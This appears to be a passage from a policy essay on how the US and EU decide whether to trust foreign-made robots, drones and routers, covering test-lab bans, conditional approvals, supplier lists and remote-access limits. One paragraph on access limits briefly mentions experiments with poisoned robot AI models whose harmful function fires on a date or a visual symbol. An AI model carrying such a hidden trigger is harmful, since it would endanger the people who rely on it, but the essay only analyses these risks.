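The FCC used to recognize laboratories for their technical ability, regardless of who owned them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*. In May 2025 it barred laboratories owned or controlled by a "foreign adversary", a legal category that includes China and Russia. By June 2026 it had refused or withdrawn recognition for 23 laboratories under this rule.

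The strongest evidence of a bad laboratory came from checking its work. The FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) describes SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, that admitted submitting reports with data copied from other reports. FCC staff found identical test reports supporting approvals for products that were often completely different. The agency counted 33 product identifiers, although three appear twice in its list. SLG-CPC blamed inadequate checks by its review staff. The laboratory still had FCC recognition a year after the ownership rule, so comparing reports caught a problem that the rule had missed.

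On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to go much further. From 1 December 2028 it will stop recognizing laboratories, certification bodies and the organizations that accredit laboratories in countries without a reciprocal agreement with the United States. Chairman Brendan Carr said laboratories in China tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and American laboratories about 4%, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many as they do now. That could encourage hurried testing, though those laboratories have two years to expand.

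Carr's best argument is that laboratories see confidential information about products, often months before the products go on sale. A Chinese laboratory would have to hand this information over if the intelligence services demanded it under the law that also covers robot makers. He also said the laboratories could let insecure equipment into the country, but this is less persuasive because an insecure robot can pass an honestly run radio test.

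Reciprocity is a poor measure of a laboratory's honesty. In its April order, the FCC defined "Trusted Test Labs" by location, as those in the United States or in countries with suitable agreements, and gave devices they test a faster review. If Washington and Beijing signed such an agreement, a privately owned laboratory in Shenzhen could become "trusted" without changing anything it does. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports China's claim that it has repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and that the American side responded negatively.

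Supporters of the rule can say that agreements make oversight easier. The FCC (2026) notes that until 2015 it accepted tests only from the United States and countries with mutual recognition agreements, and it expects returning to this policy to strengthen enforcement. An agreement might also give the FCC someone to contact when a foreign laboratory copies test data. But the agency already had enough power to investigate SLG-CPC.

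The American system for testing devices therefore includes a judgement about the tester's origin. Testing is still useful, because a buyer who doubts a Chinese laboratory can send the same robot to one in Germany. A false report would then go undetected only if both laboratories cheated or made the same mistake.

### Who runs the Cyber Trust Mark

The Cyber Trust Mark has had similar trouble, even though it was designed to judge products by their security. The FCC chose UL Solutions, an American testing company, as lead administrator to develop the standards and test procedures. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China. Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that the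 investigation also covered other administrators with potential ties to China. The concerns made public were about UL's connections and didn't include a faulty test.

After UL withdrew, the FCC replaced it in April 2026 with the ioXt Alliance, an industry group whose members include companies that make connected devices. That avoids the worry about China, but the group may not be strict with its own members. The FCC could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the full test results and having someone else retest a sample of labelled products.

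The programme is moving again, but slowly. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a client alert from Wiley, reports that the security requirements, test methods and public list of products were still unsettled at the end of October 2026. FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty wants labels on products in 2027, four years after the government announced the programme. The FCC is taking comments until 23 December on the label's design, renewals and later checks. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) reports that the FCC also asked what to do when an administrator withdraws or loses its authority. Shoppers will need an answer because they could own a labelled camera whose certifier the FCC no longer trusts.

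An origin-based ban also needs someone reliable to check claims of origin. The FCC accepted Odyssey's false claim of American production because it relied on the company's own certification.

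## Rules that combine origin with evidence about the device

Few governments rely on origin alone or on testing alone. The American robot ban allows foreign robots that the Department of War approves, and the department tests drones for security and checks where their parts come from. The European Commission wants to add a list of risky suppliers to a law on cybersecurity certification. Lithuania has tried leaving Chinese energy equipment in place while cutting off the manufacturers' remote control.

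### What a robot maker has to disclose

A robot maker can apply for a Conditional Approval until 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Steptoe, the application must contain:

- the company's ownership, including anyone with at least 5% of the equity, the nationality of its directors and executives, and any foreign government influence or money;
- a detailed parts list with the country of origin of every component, the design and the software, and the names of whoever supplies the updates;
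- the share of the supply chain in each country, any part with only one supplier, and a plan for losing that supplier;
- a dated plan for making the robot in the United States, including the investment and the number of new jobs.

None of these items is a security test. Applicants must say where they test the robot, but the list doesn't include the test results, the source code or a record of how quickly the company fixes flaws. The department can request more information, so it may examine some robots closely, but the public can't tell how often it does.

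The omission is odd given the reasons for the ban. The agencies cited exposed vacuum cleaner cameras, the Unitree takeover exploit and the suspected backdoor in robot dogs, and K&L Gates suggests that officials will weigh applications in light of these incidents. Outsiders found all three problems by examining products. A parts list would not have revealed any of them, though the name of the company behind the robot dog's remote-access service might have prompted a question.

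Under the standard Steptoe quotes, the department will weigh national security risks, the resilience of the supply chain and the applicant's "commitment to establishing trusted manufacturing capacity in the United States". Only the Department of War can approve robots, while either it or Homeland Security can approve routers and inverters. Morgan Lewis notes that the guidance sets no timetable, that the ban still applies while an application is pending, and that the department's decisions are final.

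The national security criterion is the most relevant to trust. The disclosures about ownership and updates show who could order a change to the robot's software, which the 65% component test does not measure. But the Chinese-owned factory in Ohio would still not have to make these disclosures, because its robots count as domestic.

The application addresses the fear of a supply chain cut-off better than the cost test does, because the applicant has to name any part, however cheap, that has only one supplier and explain what would replace it.

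The commitment to American manufacturing is little evidence about the robot on sale today, since a factory that opens in 2028 can't fix a Bluetooth flaw in 2026. It may give some reason for trust in Russell Hardin's sense, because a company with a plant and staff in Tennessee has more to lose from betraying its American customers, and American courts can seize its property. The benefit is modest, and a company with large American sales has much the same interest in not betraying its customers, even without a factory.

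Yet according to *Covered List Roundup*, anyone seeking an approval must commit to an onshoring plan to move production to the United States. A Japanese manufacturer with an excellent security record apparently couldn't get approval if it wanted to keep production in Osaka.

### The first approved robots

On 9 September 2026, 43 days after the ban, the FCC (2026) announced the first approval for robots, which covers four lawnmower platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna. Davis (2026) reports that Husqvarna expects to launch them in the United States in 2027, so the department probably approved them before the final software existed.

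Husqvarna's chief executive, Glen Instone, said the approval confirmed that the company was "setting the standard for trusted robotic mowing". The approval is weak evidence for that claim, because a company could meet all the published requirements without showing anyone how its mowers handle customers' data. Husqvarna may still deserve the description, since it also has to follow EU privacy law.

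More approvals followed. *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026), which relies on another German site's list, counts 13 approved robot makers by 30 October. Most of them make industrial or logistics robots. Matic is the only vacuum cleaner company, and three big Chinese brands, Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs, are missing. It isn't publicly known whether they applied, so the department may not have turned them down.

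Matic is an American company that assembles its vacuum cleaner in California. It still needed approval because it misses the 65% threshold for components, according to the review site Vacuum Wars. The approval process made an exception to the rule for a company that nobody seems to consider a threat.

The FCC's September notice also lists approvals for 18 drone companies and 21 router companies. Netgear received its approval 22 days after the router ban, which the government had justified partly by citing Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that hijacked outdated Netgear and Cisco routers. The approval isn't absurd, since Netgear's current models are not the ones the hackers used. But Volt Typhoon showed that it matters how long a company supports its products, and the notice mentions no condition on support.

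Many approvals cover whole product lines. The ASUS approvals cover seven product series, plus repeaters and access points, and the robot guidance would let the department approve everything a particular company makes. An approval this broad is in effect a judgement about the company. That may be sensible, since the software will change anyway, but buyers shouldn't assume that a particular model was tested.

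Router approvals generally last about 18 months. Drone approvals last indefinitely if the company keeps to its onshoring plan, subject to "updated vetting of the products", and Husqvarna's approval has no end date either. The FCC treats each approval as a determination that the device does not pose a national security risk, so a drone could come to count as a risk because its maker fell behind in building a factory, even if the drone had not changed.

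Consumers may not realize how little they can learn from an approval. Consumer Reports describes the process as a way for a manufacturer to "prove that its products don't pose risks to national security". It also tests the privacy and security of robot vacuums and has found flaws in some. Its ratings are probably a better guide than an approval to whether a stranger could watch through the vacuum's camera.

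### How the Pentagon clears drones

The Pentagon's Blue UAS list comes closer to combining origin with evidence about the device. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, started the list in 2020, and the Defense Contract Management Agency now keeps it.

To get on the list, a drone must pass a check on the origin of its parts. A law from December 2019 bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras, camera mounts, ground control systems or operating software, and Congress later extended the ban to other countries. The drone must also pass a cybersecurity assessment, in which specialists examine its software and connections for weaknesses.

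The parts check is better targeted than the robot listing's cost test because it depends on what a part does. Even a $15 Chinese radio disqualifies a drone, but a Chinese propeller doesn't. If the robot listing worked this way, a company couldn't fill a robot with foreign electronics and still pass because the American wheels and frame cost enough.

Outside assessors now carry out some of the assessments. Drones can get onto the list through Green UAS, a similar scheme run by AUVSI, the trade association whose head, Michael Robbins, testified in favour of restricting Chinese robots. AUVSI knows the subject well, but its members include companies that want their drones cleared and their Chinese competitors kept out. Publishing the test reports would ease that conflict of interest. The Pentagon publishes the names of cleared drones but generally not the reports.

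There seems to be no public case of a hidden backdoor in a cleared drone, but one cleared manufacturer has had a supply problem. Skydio, a Californian company, had a drone among the first five on the list. It depended on a Chinese battery supplier, and the law did not cover batteries. After China imposed sanctions on Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration customers to one battery per drone.

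This was the cut-off that supporters of bans warn about, and it hit an American company that had passed the Pentagon's checks. Those checks may still have been good at finding security flaws, but a list of forbidden electronics can miss a dependence on something as simple as a battery. The question about sole suppliers in the Conditional Approval application would probably have revealed that dependence.

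The FCC's drone rules exempt domestic end products on the same terms as Blue UAS drones, although only the Blue UAS drones need a security assessment. The robot listing has no exemption for tested products, so a foreign robot can't gain one by passing a test.

### Europe's proposed list of high-risk suppliers

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created voluntary European certificates for technology products and services. The certificates do not depend on the supplier's nationality. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new version of the act that would keep the certificates and add a procedure for excluding suppliers.

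Under the proposal, the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. The grounds include laws that make companies report undisclosed flaws to the authorities and a lack of independent courts for challenging government orders. The EU could then identify companies under that country's control as high-risk suppliers and restrict their equipment in sensitive parts of critical sectors such as energy and transport. Mobile phone operators would have three years to remove this equipment from the key parts of their networks.

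These criteria match the argument about Chinese law much better than place of production does. A Swedish lawnmower wouldn't be affected, and a Chinese company couldn't avoid the restrictions by opening a factory in Hungary. They also depend on where the equipment is used, so the EU could keep a Chinese robot out of a power station's control room and still allow it in a furniture warehouse.

The list would do nothing about a badly made European robot, and the certificates that might help are mostly voluntary. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover that robot from December 2027, but its maker will usually assess it. A European buyer would therefore get a better-targeted judgement about origin than an American buyer, but often no independent test of the robot.

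The European Parliament and the national governments must agree to the proposal, and it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Governments that would have to pay to replace Huawei equipment have a reason to seek changes.

### Cutting off the maker's access

A government's order to a robot maker is useless if the maker can't reach the robot. Some rules therefore allow devices from distrusted makers without requiring a test, as long as the makers can't control the devices remotely.

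In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament barred companies from countries that it considers a security threat, in practice mainly China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations larger than 100 kilowatts. The rule took effect for new installations in May 2025, and owners of existing ones got another year to comply. The owner of a solar park can keep its Chinese inverters as long as no company from one of these countries can control them remotely.

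The rule still depends on a list of countries, but origin determines only who may connect. Restricting connections is far cheaper than replacing the inverters. The rule does not cover 10-kilowatt home systems, but 10,000 of them add up to 100 megawatts, as much as a small power station.

A warehouse manager could do something similar with robots in several ways:

- Local operation means that the robots and a computer in the building do all the work, so no outside server is necessary.
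- Network isolation puts the robots on a network with no connection to the internet. It works only if the robots have no connection of their own, like the 4G modem that researchers found in a lawnmower.
- Customer-held keys give the buyer a veto over updates. The maker signs an update as usual, the buyer tries it on one robot and adds a second signature, and the other robots refuse any file that lacks either signature.

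Customer-held keys only help if the code that checks the signatures works as claimed, and the maker normally writes that code. But it can be a few thousand lines long, while the robot's full software may run to millions, so a laboratory has a much better chance of checking it properly. The best argument for limiting access is that the limits are easier to check than the whole robot. A tester can't prove that a robot contains no hidden function, but can open the case, list every radio, and check whether any signal gets in or out.

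Access limits still leave some dangers. Even without a network connection, a harmful function could activate on a date written into the software, or when the camera sees a certain symbol, as in the experiments with poisoned robot models. Isolation also delays security fixes, although an isolated robot needs them less urgently.

The main drawback of isolating a robot that depends on cloud AI is that the robot loses its best model. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a computer the robot can carry. A model with 700 billion weights takes up 1,400 gigabytes and needs a rack of servers. If the rack cost $500,000 (an invented figure), a warehouse with 100 robots would pay $5,000 per robot, but a household would pay the full amount.

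The owner may not be able to buy the model, because companies with closed models usually don't hand over the weights. The alternative is an open-weight model, and many of the best of these are Chinese. A buyer who cuts off a robot maker's access to keep the Chinese government out might end up running a Chinese model. That would be a reasonable tradeoff, because the developer can't change a downloaded copy.

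Isolated robots also stop sharing what they learn with the rest of the maker's fleet, and the maker can't diagnose faults remotely. As a compromise, an independent company in the buyer's country could run the cloud service. Kaspersky offered something like this, but the Commerce Department objected that employees abroad could still access the systems. The arrangement would be stronger if the independent company held all the passwords and the maker only delivered software to it.

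### What broad bans cost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, estimates the cost of restrictions at $4.4 billion over five years. Its members would gain from looser rules because they sell or rely on many imported devices, so the figure should count as one side's estimate.

The estimate works out at $880 million a year. Even if it is right, the restrictions could be worth the cost. If a foreign government's sabotage of American robots would do, say, $100 billion of damage, restrictions that lowered the annual chance of it by 0.9 percentage points would pay for themselves. If they lowered it by only 0.1 points, they would cost almost nine times what they saved. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the risk a ban removes, which the trade group's estimate doesn't measure.

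The objection that the rule also catches allied products is stronger. Morrison Foerster notes that most people understand the rule to target China, yet robot makers in Sweden and Japan have to show an American military department their shareholders, parts lists and investment plans to be exempted. Some will decide that the American market isn't worth the trouble, which will leave American buyers with fewer suppliers and more dependent on each one.

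Supporters of broad bans can reply that narrow lists invite evasion. The FCC had to pursue each seller of DJI lookalikes separately. A ban on all foreign production covers a new brand from Shenzhen from its first day, without the regulator having to work out who owns it or prove a connection that the companies are trying to hide.

This is a good argument against a list of company names, but there are options between such a list and a ban on all foreign makers. A government could apply an ownership test, as the connected-vehicle rule does, and exempt makers in allied countries that disclose who owns them and who controls their updates. A Chinese company could lie in its disclosure, but a company can also lie about having an American factory, as the Odyssey Robot case showed.

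The Conditional Approval form already includes the right questions about ownership and updates. Washington could put them to every robot maker, including domestic ones, add an independent security test, and drop the requirement for a factory plan. That would catch a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio and spare a Japanese maker in Osaka. It would lose some of the ban's industrial benefit, and officials who want American factories for military reasons would object, but they could subsidize those factories directly.

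### Three purchases

How much weight to give origin, testing and access limits depends on the harm a buyer fears. In general, they contribute the following.

| Feared harm | Origin | Testing | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert data collection | Shows which government could demand the data | Finds regular transmissions, may miss dormant ones | Keep the data in the building if they cover every radio |
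| Remote takeover or sabotage | Shows who could order it | Finds ordinary flaws, may miss hidden triggers | Block remote commands, but not triggers in the software |
| Supplier cut-off | The main evidence about how likely it is | Shows how much it would hurt | Keep the robot running without the maker's servers, but don't supply spare parts |
| Careless engineering | Very little | The main evidence | Make flaws harder to reach |

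#### A warehouse robot

Suppose a furniture company is considering 100 Chinese warehouse robots of a model the FCC authorized before the ban. A competitor or a foreign agency could learn something from the floor plan and stock movements, but an injury or a shutdown of the whole warehouse would be more serious.

Access limits suit this buyer well because the company has its own network, probably has technical staff, and can spread the cost of a local server over its fleet. A laboratory would need to confirm that the robots have no hidden modem and that a separate safety system stops them near people even if the AI model misbehaves.

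In the earlier Bayes example, which used invented numbers, a suspect device that had passed a test still had a 4.1% chance of hiding hostile access. If isolation made nine in ten such cases harmless, the risk would fall to about 0.4%, below the 1% average for all devices. But the company couldn't count on the robots failing independently, since a modem that one inspection missed would be in all 100 robots.

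Origin matters most for spare parts. The furniture company could keep operating if its supply were cut off, provided it held a year's stock of wheels, batteries and sensors and bought part of its fleet from a second supplier in another country. If it also isolated and tested the robots, it could reasonably buy them. A factory that makes missile parts should not, because a foreign intelligence service would have reason to put far more effort into getting past the same precautions.

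#### A police drone

Suppose a police department is choosing between an older DJI drone that is still authorized and an American drone with a Conditional Approval. Either one would film suspects, victims and bystanders, and would have to work when officers are searching for a missing person.

The department would lose fairly little by cutting the drone's connection to DJI, because an officer can fly it from a handheld controller without the internet. The department could keep DJI's app in offline mode, install updates by cable after trying them on one drone, and send live video through its own server. FTI's test of the offline mode and OnDefend's later audit are reassuring, as long as every officer keeps that mode on.

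Drones from American companies need the same checks. The approved drones include the Alpha from Flock Safety, an American company that sells cameras to police. In December 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that dozens of Flock's cameras had been streaming to the open internet without a password. The Alpha doesn't necessarily have the same fault, but a police chief should ask for a test of its cloud service before buying it rather than rely on the approval.

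An audited DJI drone in offline mode seems justified for finding lost hikers and mapping car crashes, particularly if the alternative is no drone. The department should stock batteries, and Skydio's experience suggests doing so for American drones as well. For work that would interest the Chinese government, such as protecting a visiting dissident, a drone from the Blue UAS list is the better choice because it has both a favourable origin and a security assessment. The department could buy one or two of these without replacing the whole fleet.

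#### A home humanoid

The home humanoid is the hardest case, because the access limits that help the other two buyers would disable much of what the robot does. It probably relies on a large cloud model to understand a request like "put the shopping away". Some makers also offer remote human operators. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it said that staff could operate the robot remotely, with the owner's permission, for chores it hadn't learned. A household that blocked all outside connections would lose both kinds of help, and few households have anyone who could set up the block.

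The possible harms are also more personal. The robot's cameras and microphones can capture bedrooms and arguments, and a takeover would give a stranger control of a heavy machine with hands. The owner couldn't safely stop it just by cutting its power.

Origin helps determine whose law governs a robot's recordings, so a family might reasonably prefer a maker that its own courts can reach. Whether the robot counts as a domestic end product is much less useful, since a humanoid with 70% American parts could still send its video anywhere. Tests could reveal weak passwords, unexplained connections and flaws in the remote-operation system, but testers can't yet rely on a finished international safety standard for robots that balance.

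A household could justify using a humanoid robot if the maker published an independent security test, ran basic movement and safety functions on the robot itself, and fitted a physical switch for the cameras and microphones. The robot should also show clearly when a person is operating it, and the maker should promise security updates for a stated number of years. The same conditions apply to robots from California and Hangzhou, although the Californian one would start with an advantage in legal protection. If no humanoid on sale meets them, a family with small children would do better to wait.
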